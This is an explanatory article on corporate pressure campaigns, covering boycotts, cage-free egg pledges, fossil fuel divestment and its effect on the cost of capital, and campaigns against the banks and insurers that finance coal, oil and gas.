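# Campaigns Against Companies: From Fossil Fuel Divestment to Pressure on AI Labs

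## How campaigns put pressure on companies, and why climate activists turned to them

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to change what a company does by pressing the company itself, through boycotts, protests, shareholder votes, or pressure on the firms it does business with. Boycotts go back at least to the Boston Tea Party and the British movement against slavery, as King notes in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). Since about 2012, climate activists have relied heavily on corporate campaigns against the coal, oil and gas industries, and more recently other campaigners have used them against companies that build artificial intelligence.

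Scholars call this private politics. The term's usual meaning comes from the economist David Baron, whose *Private Politics* (2003) applied it to conflicts that people pursue and settle without relying on the law or government. His plainest example, in *Going Head to Head* (2003), is Greenpeace's boycott of Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics. Greenpeace launched the boycott in 2000, as the city prepared for the Games, because Coca-Cola's drinks machines used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban HFCs. Instead it offered the public a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap, to paste on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

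A campaign's ask is the specific change it demands, here an end to HFCs. A concession is any change the company makes in response, whether or not it meets the whole ask. A secondary target is a company that campaigners press because their real target depends on it, as a mine depends on its bank or a television programme on its advertisers. In 1990, for example, Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring shows the group objected to. After two months, the chain was paying for newspaper advertisements defending its values.

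### What a campaign can cost a company

Lost sales are the most obvious cost. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it and brought journalists with them, and German drivers began to avoid Shell's petrol stations. Sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas, according to Baron. Shell abandoned the plan within weeks.

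Petrol was a good product to boycott because drivers can easily switch brands. Baron points out that a maker of machine tools, which sells to other businesses, is much less vulnerable. So is a coal mining company that sells to power stations, which is largely why climate campaigners so often go after secondary targets.

Campaigns can also harm companies that don't sell to shoppers. Ayling and Gunningham (2015), in *Non-state governance and climate policy*, describe how stigma could make investors less sure of a fossil fuel company's future and make customers, contractors and suppliers more likely to walk away. Less certain investors will usually want a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. If an insurer withdraws, a project can also be delayed, because lenders are reluctant to fund what nobody will insure. Recruits may refuse to join, and staff may leave or publicly side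 with the campaigners, as the workers' representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board did during the Brent Spar affair. The trade publication SupplyChainBrain also lists legal fees, demands on managers' time and unwelcome attention from regulators. Politicians may distance themselves too, as a study summarised in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* found that they return a larger share of a company's campaign donations after a boycott.

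King sorts these costs into two groups. "Market disruption" damages a company's ability to gain or use resources such as revenue, and is measured by the fall in its share price. "Mediated disruption" damages its reputation through third parties, mostly the press. In data on US boycotts from 1990 to 2005, the fall in share price depended more on which company the activists targeted than on the activists themselves. Demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and a formal organisation brought news coverage but had no direct effect on the share price. A good reputation protected a company from investors' first reaction, but then made it a more attractive story for journalists. Coverage seems to matter a great deal, since King had found in earlier work that boycotts were most likely to win concessions when they received a lot of media attention.

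Past studies that King cites suggest that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Prominent boycotts are not a representative sample, though, and Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that succeeded. But he also argues that counting campaigns understates their influence, because companies change their policies to avoid becoming targets. Counting vetoes would understate the importance of the president's veto in the same way, because Congress writes its bills to avoid them.

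Shareholders can put pressure on a company through resolutions and proxy fights. A shareholder resolution is a proposal that shareholders put to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States the result is usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority, but the vote creates publicity and shows directors what shareholders think. In May 2021, for instance, 61 percent of the votes at Chevron backed a call for cuts in emissions from its supply chain and the products it sells, according to DeSmog's *Shareholder Activism Faces Big Oil Obstruction Playbook When Pushing for Climate Action*. In a proxy fight, a shareholder goes further and asks the others to elect its own candidates to the board. The name comes from the fact that most shareholders authorise someone else, a proxy, to cast their votes. If the challenger wins, its candidates take part in the board's decisions.

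### When a company gives in

Tyler Johnston, who had worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, offered a rule of thumb in 2023 in a comment on a post by Jamie Harris about campaigns for AI safety. Let *W* be what the company expects to lose by withstanding the campaign, and *C* what it expects to lose by conceding. The company gives in if

*W* ≥ *C*.

The political scientist Joseph Luders had already explained the successes and failures of the US civil rights movement in similar terms. In *Local Struggles* (2012), he examined how the movement's targets weighed "disruption costs" against "concession costs", given how vulnerable they were to its tactics and how they expected others to act.

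Campaigners can therefore win by raising *W* or by making a demand with a smaller *C*. They may not need to do any damage, because both quantities are the company's estimates and a credible threat can be enough.

Jesse Jackson's dispute with the brewer Anheuser-Busch shows the rule working against a campaign. In 1982 Jackson threatened a national boycott unless 15 percent of the company's bank deposits, wholesalers and purchases went to black-owned businesses, which was a large demand. The company had good relations with black leaders in its home city of St Louis and a minority employment record it was willing to publicise, so it had reason to think a boycott would fail. It refused, and Jackson backed down the next year.

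Johnston called the rule an oversimplification and a speculation from experience. Managers have motives other than profit, and both sides of the inequality are hard to estimate because a concession can bring good publicity but can also mark the company as an easy target for the next campaign. Outsiders also rarely see the company's estimates. If they infer them from the outcome (the company gave in, so *W* must have been larger), the rule fits any outcome and cannot predict one. It is useful only where someone can roughly estimate at least one side in advance.

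### Cage-free eggs

Johnston had in mind one such case, the campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A company can start buying cage-free eggs within weeks or months, and doing so raises the price of only one ingredient, by a percentage he put in the low double digits.

Suppose a restaurant chain has $3 billion in sales and spends $20 million a year on eggs (the figures are invented). If cage-free eggs cost 15 percent more, conceding costs $3 million a year. If the chain makes 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, a campaign does the same damage by driving away $15 million of sales, or half of one percent. The campaign also adds legal costs and takes up executives' time, so it can do that much damage by driving away even fewer customers. The chain can also work out that conceding will cost it at most about $3 million a year.

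An oil company asked to leave its reserves in the ground can make the same calculation, but it will get a very different answer because it is being asked to give up most of its business. Johnston thought this partly explained why so much bad publicity had done little to slow the industry, and he had a similar worry about AI companies.

More than 2,750 food companies have given in to pressure and pledged to remove cages from their supply chains, according to the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, 2025). By July 2025, companies had kept 92 percent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier.

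That figure is impressive but has some weaknesses. It comes from the campaigners, who monitor the pledges through their own reports, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. It counts pledges rather than hens, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket giant. It also leaves out the many pledges with a 2025 deadline, which have gone worse. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that the American grocer missed its deadline. Mukha's *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (2026) found that most of the businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered. Ten multinationals had pledged to go cage-free worldwide by that year, but none had confirmed doing so in Asia by early November 2026, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), an advocates' press release on LiveNews.co.nz.

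The release quotes the companies' own reports, which show large gaps between regions. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its US hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever reached 100 percent in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, for 2023, is 7 percent. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever's efforts in August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, but Unilever has since said it will end its global commitment.

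Johnston's rule partly explains this if a company faces the choice twice, first when it makes the promise and again when it has to keep it. Making the promise costs almost nothing, and the company is under protest at the time. The expense comes years later, when the campaigners may have moved on, and it is larger where cage-free farms are scarce. Kraft Heinz now commits to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and will "monitor the availability and affordability" of them elsewhere. Still, The Humane League (2026) found that most of the US food and drink manufacturers it evaluated had followed through, although some had removed their policies or stopped reporting.

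### Four results

The egg campaigns won 2,750 promises and got companies to keep most of the ones due by 2024.

Change across the industry has to be measured separately, by the share of hens kept outside cages, because the industry includes companies that never made a pledge. In the United States, that share rose from 10 to 48 percent in about a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a reworked press release. But eleven states have passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, so the increase cannot be due to the pledges alone.

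The last step is a change in the harm itself, which for eggs means less suffering. That depends on how much better a hen's life is in a barn than in a cage, and on whether producers sell the caged eggs to another buyer. When a harmful activity moves to places or companies that a pledge does not cover, it is called leakage. Leakage is a constant problem for climate campaigns because when a company sells an oil field under pressure, the new owner can keep pumping.

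The Brent Spar campaign shows how much these results can differ. Greenpeace got Shell to abandon its plan to dump the Brent Spar at sea. But the chairman of Shell Germany had said that, according to the studies, deep-sea disposal was the best option for the environment. If he was right, the campaign got everything it asked for without benefiting the sea.

### From governments to companies

For about two decades, most climate groups focused on governments. Green (2018), in *'Keep it in the ground'*, calls their approach technocratic because professional staff made technical arguments for treaties, national targets and emissions trading. The groups had little money compared with the fossil fuel industry, and public concern was widespread but shallow.

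Two defeats discredited this approach for many activists. In December 2009 the UN summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding treaty. The next month, an organiser of the climate group 350.org wrote in Common Dreams (2010) that 112 countries had endorsed the group's target for atmospheric carbon dioxide, but that the United States and China had not. The organiser blamed the Senate and the fossil fuel lobby for President Obama's position. Common Dreams reported that by February some activists were shifting their attention to particular power plants and mines. A spokesman for one group, Rising Tide, said it had never wanted an international agreement.

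The second defeat was the failure of a cap-and-trade bill in the US Congress. A cap-and-trade law limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit within that limit. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had negotiated a detailed plan for one, and in June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to get them.

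Environmentalists drew different lessons. *Naming the Problem* (2013), a post-mortem by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, argued that the coalition had bargained with insiders and neglected to build a movement that could push back against the Tea Party, the conservative revolt then keeping Republican politicians in line. Groups further left, such as Greenpeace and 350.org, thought the coalition should not have bargained with polluters at all. Mary Anne Hitt, director of the Sierra Club's campaign against coal power, blamed the coal lobby, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013).

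Bill McKibben, a founder of 350.org, thought the lobbying had been worth a try. He argued in Grist that it failed because senators could see that the green groups "lacked the ability to inflict pain or offer reward". In terms of Johnston's rule, with a senator in place of a company, *W* was close to zero. Activists had more ways to put pressure on a company, through its customers, lenders and recruits, and they didn't need 60 Senate votes to do it.

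Some of the leaders of this turn already had experience with corporate campaigns. Michael Brune, who took over the Sierra Club in March 2010 and made it more combative towards corporations, came from the Rainforest Action Network, which had a record of such campaigns. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* quotes him as saying, while he was there, "We felt we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government." Climate activists had also targeted companies before 2010, though less of the movement took part. Greenpeace tried, with little success, to talk insurers out of fossil fuel investments in the early 1990s, and it helped launch a boycott of Exxon Mobil's petrol stations in 2001.

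Green thinks companies also made a better story. A mine or a pipeline is easier to picture than "350 ppm", the carbon dioxide level that 350.org had named itself after. People who live near one also have reasons to dislike it that are unrelated to the climate. And it is easier to blame an industry than the everyday behaviour of billions of people.

Skocpol doubted that this could replace legislation. She found it hard to imagine the whole US energy economy changing without Congress, and asked whether the groups on the left had given up on a carbon cap. They mostly had not, and Ayling and Gunningham list laws, such as a carbon tax or a ban on further drilling, among the ultimate aims of the campaign to make investors sell their fossil fuel shares. Students had begun that campaign on American campuses in 2011, and it was active on 210 of them by the time McKibben replied to Skocpol.

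## Fossil fuel divestment

Divestment means selling shares or bonds in a company or industry, or pledging to hold none. The fossil fuel campaign began at Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college outside Philadelphia. Students there formed Swarthmore Mountain Justice in October 2010 and began their campaign the next spring, according to *Divestment Timeline*, a chronology on a Swarthmore website. The student wing of the Sierra Club helped start similar campaigns at the universities of North Carolina and Illinois, but the club's *Divestment Goes Global* counts only a handful of campus groups before the summer of 2012.

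In July 2012, Bill McKibben published "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math" in Rolling Stone. The article rested on three numbers. Governments had agreed to keep warming below 2 degrees Celsius. To have a reasonable chance of that, people could release about 565 billion more tons of carbon dioxide by mid-century. But burning the coal, oil and gas that companies and countries already counted as reserves would release 2,795 billion tons, about five times as much. Most of those reserves therefore had to stay in the ground, but the industry's business was to extract them. McKibben also thought that movements need enemies, as Earthjustice's *The New Math* recounts, and he called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". His model was the 1980s campaign that pressed universities to sell their shares in companies operating in apartheid South Africa.

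In November he and 350.org began a speaking tour, which The Rumpus (2012) covered. Two days earlier, the trustees of Unity College in Maine had voted unanimously to divest, making it the first American college to do so. In WHYY's *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born*, Swarthmore student Sara Blazevic said the movement had grown from a handful of campaigns to "literally hundreds". Campaigns usually asked a college to sell its holdings in the top 200 fossil fuel companies, and students often offered it five years to do so.

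Most boards refused to divest. Swarthmore's board calculated in 2013 that divesting would cost the college's $1.9 billion endowment between $11 million and $15 million a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 percent, and argued that this would hurt its ability to admit students regardless of their means. Students responded in 2015 with a sit-in outside the finance offices that lasted more than three weeks. The board probably overestimated the cost. Plantinga and Scholtens (2023), in *The finance perspective on fossil fuel divestment*, reviewed the research and found that all but one of the studies showed no significant effect on investors' returns.

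### What the pledges add up to

The number of institutions that had pledged to divest grew from 181 in September 2014 to 1,591 in 2023. It is now 1,731, according to the *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database*, which the campaign group 350.org started and another, Stand.earth, now runs. Churches and religious orders make up a large part of the list. During the UN climate summit in November 2026, another 33 faith institutions announced that they were divesting, ICN reported in *As COP31 meets, new wave of faith institutions divest from fossil fuels*.

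The database also gives a total of $40.76 trillion, which is the value of everything the institutions manage, as Stand.earth explained to CleanTechnica in *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). Nobody knows how much they have sold. When the Dutch pension fund PFZW pledged in 2015 to sell its coal shares and cut back on other fossil fuels, the total included all €161 billion it managed. 350.org's *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015) stated that its headline figure was not the amount of money divested, but Stand.earth's *New Report* (2021) announced "$39.2 trillion in capital blocked from fossil fuels", which is wrong by the database's own definition.

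Three American colleges that disclosed their holdings around 2015 had between 1.4 and 5 percent of their endowments in fossil fuels, according to WHYY. If every institution on the list had held a similar share and sold all of it, the sales would come to roughly $0.6 trillion to $2 trillion. The real figure must be well below $2 trillion, because many pledges cover only coal, and some members of the list, such as 350.org itself, presumably had little or nothing to sell. The list's reported total assets have stayed at $40.76 trillion since November 2025, although 64 institutions have joined since then, so either the new members' assets are tiny or nobody has updated the total.

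Ownership records are a better guide than pledges to whether investors have divested. *Divestment From Fossil Fuels* (Trouvé and Naef, 2025) draws on 30 million investor positions in the 312 largest fossil fuel companies. Some of the religious organisations, universities and public bodies that had pledged to divest did sell. Large investors' short-term selling mostly followed energy prices, and very few had reduced their holdings over the long term in response to the prospect of climate policy.

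Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution has kept its pledge. In 2021 Harvard said it would let its remaining fossil fuel investments expire. Private equity funds focused on finding and developing fossil fuels made up less than 2 percent of its endowment in the 2023 fiscal year. In October 2026 the university's investment managers published a climate update without that figure and declined to supply it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Resumes Climate Updates After Skipping Report Last Year* (2026). The managers still own roughly 60 percent of an energy fund with shares in Sable Offshore, an oil company. In *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?* (2026), Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli, who lead the student campaign, accuse Harvard of having "effectively gone back on its word". The accusation may be too strong, since Harvard promised to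 let old investments run out, which takes years, but outsiders cannot check without the figure.

### Why someone else buys the shares

Suppose Harvard sells a million shares in Exxon Mobil. Exxon loses no money that day, because it received its money when it first issued the shares. Harvard has to find a buyer, and other investors already hold as much Exxon as they want at today's price, so the price has to fall a little before one of them will take more. The buyer then gets the same claim on Exxon's future profits for less money and can expect a higher return. The return that investors require is Exxon's cost of capital, so the cost of capital has gone up. In principle, Exxon will now drop projects that would have earned only just enough at the old rate, and will grow more slowly. (A company that lives on fresh investment, as many AI labs do, would feel this sooner than one that can pay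 for new wells out of its profits.)

How far the price has to fall depends on how much the buyer minds owning more oil shares. A buyer might sell some software shares to pay for the Exxon shares. If oil and software shares mostly rise and fall together, the swap hardly changes the risk of the portfolio, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade the buyer.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They divide companies into clean and dirty ones, and suppose that some investors refuse to hold the dirty ones while everyone else cares only about risk and return. Compared with a market where nobody refuses, the extra return that dirty companies must offer over clean ones rises by approximately

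*MRP* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

*MRP* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors get for holding shares instead of a safe asset. The other three terms are the inputs that matter:

- *V* is the share of the stock market, by value, that the dirty companies make up.
- *γ* is the fraction of investors' capital that refuses to hold them. If 2 percent refuses, the other 98 percent has to hold about 2 percent more of the dirty shares than before, and *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is that increase.
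- *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. The term 1 − *ρ*² is the part of the dirty companies' risk that clean shares don't already carry, and buyers want compensation only for that part.

In a 2023 presentation of the paper, Berk and van Binsbergen put in a risk premium of 6 percent. They defined dirty companies as those in a broad US share index that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its ethical version, which gave *V* = 27 percent and *ρ* = 0.93. For *γ* they used 2 percent, the fraction of mutual fund money in funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. The result is

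0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045,

or a little under half a basis point, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. (They report 0.44.) If investors wanted a 10 percent return from a dirty company before the campaign, they would want about 10.004 percent after it. No oil company would cancel a project over that.

Other estimates of the inputs don't rescue the campaign. A stricter definition of dirty companies, with *V* at 18 percent and a correlation of 0.8, gives 0.79 basis points. The highest estimates of *γ* come from the ethical investment industry and are around 33 percent. Keeping the other inputs fixed, the formula gives:

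| Share of capital that refuses dirty companies | Rise in their cost of capital, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 |
| 33% | 11 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 80% | 88 |
| 90% | 197 |

Divestment has little effect on a company's cost of capital until most investors have divested. The effect then climbs steeply, because the few remaining buyers have to hold nearly all the divested shares. Raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point would require investors with 82 percent of all capital to divest. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that socially responsible investors would need to make up over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

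The model covers ethical investing in general. Fossil fuel companies are a much smaller group, and their shares follow the rest of the market less closely, but these two differences affect the result in opposite directions. If fossil fuel companies were 5 percent of the market and had a correlation of 0.5 with everything else (numbers chosen only for illustration), the formula would give 0.46 basis points, almost exactly the original result. The formula also assumes that dirty shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If the variance of their returns were twice the market's, the result would double but stay under one basis point.

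Berk and van Binsbergen then tested the prediction on companies that entered or left FTSE's ethical index between 2002 and 2021. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about a quarter of one percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Divestment is also limited by who owns the world's fossil fuel reserves, a factor the formula leaves out. Listed companies hold only about a quarter of them, according to Plantinga and Scholtens, so trading on a stock exchange cannot affect the owners of the rest.

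### Studies that do find an effect

The model assumes that investors readily swap one share for another, but real investors may be less willing to do so. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that sin stocks, such as tobacco and gambling companies, were 15 to 20 percent undervalued because many institutions avoided them, and that they later beat comparable shares by 3.5 percent a year. That would be a large increase in the cost of capital. Plantinga and Scholtens reply that these shares are riskier, and that investors would have wanted higher returns for that risk anyway.

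Event studies test whether the fossil fuel campaign itself had an effect by comparing a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Dordi and Weber (2019) found that fossil fuel shares fell significantly around divestment announcements, over windows of one day and ten days. Such a fall shows that traders noticed, but it is little evidence of a change in the cost of capital unless it lasts, because a brief fall does not hurt a company that raises no money during those ten days.

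Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues followed companies for longer in *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*. They used the quarterly holdings of 176 ESG funds from 2013 to 2022 to identify 45,397 cases in which a fund sold its entire holding in a company. The company's shares tended to do worse afterwards. When many funds sold in the same quarter, the shares did worse still and had not recovered five quarters later. The cost of capital also rose, though more slowly, especially for debt.

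This is the best evidence here against Berk and van Binsbergen, but it has a weakness. Most of these funds follow an index and sell a company's shares when the index drops it. An index may drop a company because its record has deteriorated or its business is shrinking, and either could lower the share price even if the funds didn't sell.

Gehricke and colleagues think the most convincing study is by Rohleder and colleagues (2022), who looked at actively managed mutual funds. Companies with high emissions relative to their revenue faced heavier selling, their share prices fell, and they later reduced their emissions per dollar of revenue. This is the full sequence campaigners hope for, although companies under that much pressure from investors were probably also under pressure from regulators and customers.

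Debt may matter more than shares, because an established oil company borrows regularly and seldom needs to issue new stock. Eccles and colleagues (2022) compared companies in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons and fossil fuels with other companies. They found that companies in these industries paid significantly more for new debt, but found no significant difference in the cost of new equity. They did not examine divestment directly, and lenders might charge these industries more because they expect lawsuits and new laws.

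Cojoianu and colleagues (2021) studied how much money oil and gas companies raised in 33 countries. Companies raised less in countries where more domestic investors had pledged to divest. But banks in countries with strict environmental policies financed more oil and gas abroad, which is a form of leakage.

Plantinga and Scholtens think the statistically detectable effects of divestment are generally too small to matter. In the studies they reviewed, divestment raised companies' cost of capital and lowered their value, but only very slightly, and research on emissions had not yet found a significant effect.

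### Whether dearer capital helps

Even a large rise in the cost of capital might not reduce pollution, and Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argued in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) that it could increase pollution. They found that the most polluting companies emitted more per dollar of revenue after their financing became more expensive, and less after it became cheaper. Companies that were already green barely changed in either case.

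Their explanation is that cleaning up costs money now and pays off later. A cement maker that has to pay more to borrow will keep its old kiln running instead of replacing it. An insurer emits so little that cheap capital cannot make it much cleaner. An investor who moves money from the cement maker to the insurer would then do harm with no offsetting benefit.

A company may shrink when capital becomes more expensive, so its total emissions can fall even if its emissions per dollar of sales rise. If sales fall by 20 percent and emissions per dollar rise by 10 percent, total emissions fall by 12 percent. The changes in financing costs that Hartzmark and Shue studied also came largely from ordinary changes in how well companies and their industries were doing. Companies may respond differently to a divestment campaign, because it gives them a way to win investors back. Rohleder and colleagues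 studied what happened after investors sold their holdings, and found that companies became cleaner.

That last reply works only if investors reward improvement, and Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds mostly don't. A blanket pledge never to own oil companies doesn't either, since an oil company that reforms remains excluded. Plantinga and Scholtens describe an alternative called tilting, in which investors hold less of a dirty industry but keep its best companies, giving the others a reason to catch up.

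If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, however, both the worry and the hope are overblown, because a rise of half a basis point in the cost of capital will not stop a cement maker from buying a new kiln.

### Stigma

McKibben told WHYY that the aim of divestment was "politically bankrupting" fossil fuel companies. He argued that these companies are profitable because they can put their waste into the air for free, and that they can do so because they have power over politicians. He thought that if universities and churches treat the industry as disreputable, politicians will become warier of its money and readier to limit emissions. He never claimed that the sales would deprive the industry of money. When Jarvis (2013), in *Divestment*, asked whether other investors would buy the shares, he agreed that they would and said, "We're not looking to bankrupt Exxon."

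Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) gave this argument its most influential academic support in an Oxford University report, *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and South Africa, and concluded that selling shares would probably have little direct effect, even if university endowments and public pension funds sold everything they could. They considered stigma the greater threat to companies and found that restrictive laws had followed almost all of these campaigns.

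The South Africa campaign is a good test of the stigma argument because it seems to have had no financial effect. Teoh and colleagues (1999) found no evidence that it lowered the market value of the companies it targeted, mainly because less concerned investors bought the shares. Yet Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, at the height of the campus protests. This fits the stigma argument but doesn't prove it. People campaign against an industry or a government when opinion is already turning against it, and the same change of opinion can produce a law without divestment. Scholars also tend to review famous campaigns, which are more likely to have succeeded.

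The clearest evidence of the divestment campaign's effects concerns public debate. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman analysed the language of the American debate as the campaign spread. They found that divestment itself won only limited acceptance, but previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, received more attention and seemed more respectable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme demand makes a moderate one easier to accept.

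*Voice Through Divestment* adds that the campaign won mass-media coverage and that pledges often came before net-zero commitments by the cities, regions or countries where the divesting institutions had influence. This timing suggests that divestment may have contributed to the commitments, though climate policy was probably already popular in cities whose universities divested.

The industry took some notice of the divestment campaign. Shell warned in its 2017 annual report that continued divestment "could have a material adverse effect on the price of our securities", as Gehricke and colleagues point out. Annual reports list many risks, so the warning shows only that Shell's lawyers thought the campaign worth mentioning.

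Andrew Holland of the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, doubted that stigma could work against companies whose product everyone needs. In 2015 most drivers could not give up petrol the way smokers can give up cigarettes. He seems to have been right about sales, but his objection has less force against McKibben's argument, which requires only that politicians distance themselves from the companies. The political results in the United States are poor, since it still has no national carbon tax or cap on emissions.

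If the campaign's aim is to stigmatize fossil fuel companies, the pledge total is a poor measure of its success. McKibben thought that "in many ways a fight is as good as a win". A pension fund that quietly sells $100 million of shares adds more to the total than Swarthmore, where the board refused to divest but the sit-in made the news for weeks.

### Selling or voting

An investor who sells also gives up the right to vote. The usual alternative is engagement, which means keeping the shares and using votes and meetings to change the company. Berk and van Binsbergen prefer engagement, partly because people who sell on principle are likely to care more about the climate than their buyers. Each sale therefore leaves the company with shareholders who are slightly less likely to press it to change.

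Broccardo, Hart and Zingales made the theoretical case for voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a clean-up that would prevent $150 million of damage to other people. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, while society as a whole would gain a net $50 million. Even if she gives other people's money only a hundred-thousandth of the weight she gives her own, that gain is worth $500 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. If most shareholders are like her, the company cleans up, which is the best result for society.

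An individual investor has little reason to sell her shares in a polluting company. Her sale hardly moves the price and someone else buys the shares, so she does almost no good in exchange for any return she gives up. Even people who care somewhat about pollution may therefore keep their shares, and too few will sell to change anything.

This depends on most shareholders caring at least a little. If most don't care at all, they will outvote the rest, and Gehricke and colleagues note that selling is then the only strategy in the model that can push companies to improve. The model also assumes that shareholders cast their own votes and that the results are binding. In reality, fund managers cast many votes on behalf of savers, and most American shareholder resolutions are advisory.

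Shareholder engagement has had mixed results. Gehricke and colleagues cite a summary by Kölbel and colleagues (2020) of five studies, in which companies complied with between 18 and 60 percent of shareholders' requests, depending on what the shareholders wanted and how the researchers measured success. Some of the studies counted a better ESG rating as a success. In 2021, the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won seats on ExxonMobil's board. But Plantinga and Scholtens found no evidence that voting, engagement or divestment had reduced greenhouse gas emissions.

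Shareholder engagement suits some demands better than others. Shareholders can ask an oil company to fix leaking pipes and expect it to listen, since it can sell the gas it saves. But McKibben's numbers imply that the company should leave most of its reserves in the ground. An investor that owns shares in a thousand other companies could vote for that and survive the loss, but the executives, who run the company between shareholder meetings, would lose their jobs. Naomi Klein said of the industry in McKibben's article that "wrecking the planet is their business model", which was the campaigners' case against engagement.

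Investors can also refuse to supply new money, for instance by boycotting newly issued shares. Plantinga and Scholtens consider this more effective than selling existing shares, because a project that cannot raise enough money may have to stop. Berk and van Binsbergen are sceptical of this too, since they expect any profitable project to find another backer. Something similar may have happened with bank finance. An interviewee told the German broadcaster DW that although some banks had cut back, the total going to fossil fuels "was always the same", because others had stepped in.

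## Campaigns against the banks and insurers of coal, oil and gas

A company with a working oil field can keep operating for years with a low share price, but energy companies need new money to dig a mine or build a power plant, and they mostly borrow it. Between 2011 and 2021, listed electric utilities raised more than four times as much from new debt as from new shares, after subtracting repayments and buybacks, according to *Drivers of Firm Investment in Low and High-Carbon Energy*. Banks lend this money themselves or underwrite bonds, which means arranging the sale of a company's debt to other investors.

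Lenders are harder to replace than shareholders. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares that a university sells, but few institutions can arrange a billion-dollar loan for a coal plant. A new bank would also have to learn what a mining company's longtime bank already knows about its mines and managers, and would wonder why that bank had left. Green and Vallée (2024) estimate in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* that the banks that had adopted policies against financing coal once provided 60 percent of the industry's debt.

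Insurance can be an even tighter constraint. American coal mines cannot legally operate without it, and the average mine has fewer than two insurers at a time, according to *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2026). Peter Bosshard of the campaign Insure Our Future told Fortune (2022) that insurance was "the Achilles heel of the fossil fuel industry".

Banks and insurers also have less to lose by conceding than an oil company does. Wall Street's biggest banks earned about $2.9 billion from oil, gas and coal financing in 2025, and $3.7 billion from climate-related deals, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026). JPMorgan Chase alone takes in well over $150 billion a year from all its business. *C* in Johnston's rule is therefore small for such a company, so a campaign can succeed with a modest *W*.

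### Rankings and protests

Rainforest Action Network, the Dutch group BankTrack and six other organisations publish a yearly ranking of the world's largest banks by how much they finance fossil fuels. The latest edition, *Banking on Climate Chaos* (2026), covers 65 banks. JPMorgan Chase ranks first, with $58.2 billion in financing in 2025. The researchers add up each bank's share of loans and bond sales, and reduce the amount if fossil fuels are only part of the client's business. They show banks the figures before publication so the banks can object. The ranking gives journalists a new story every year and lets customers compare banks that otherwise look much alike.

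Insure Our Future is a coalition whose members include the Sierra Club, Public Citizen and the German group Urgewald. Its *Scorecard on Insurance, Fossil Fuels and the Climate Emergency* grades 30 leading insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). The coalition asks them to stop covering new coal, oil and gas projects immediately and to phase out cover for existing ones.

Retail banks have well-known names, so campaigners can demonstrate where customers and staff will see them, as they did against JPMorgan Chase in Plano, Texas, in 2018. Reinsurers have no branches to picket, but in October 2021 activists went to the industry's meeting in Baden-Baden, Germany, dressed as the chief executives of Swiss Re, Munich Re and Lloyd's. Common Dreams' *Climate Scorecard Shows Insurance Industry 'Pouring Gasoline on the Fire'* (2021) includes a photograph of them. Campaigners who own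 a few shares can also question directors at annual meetings. The Stop Adani campaign put similar pressure on the lenders and insurers of a single Australian mine.

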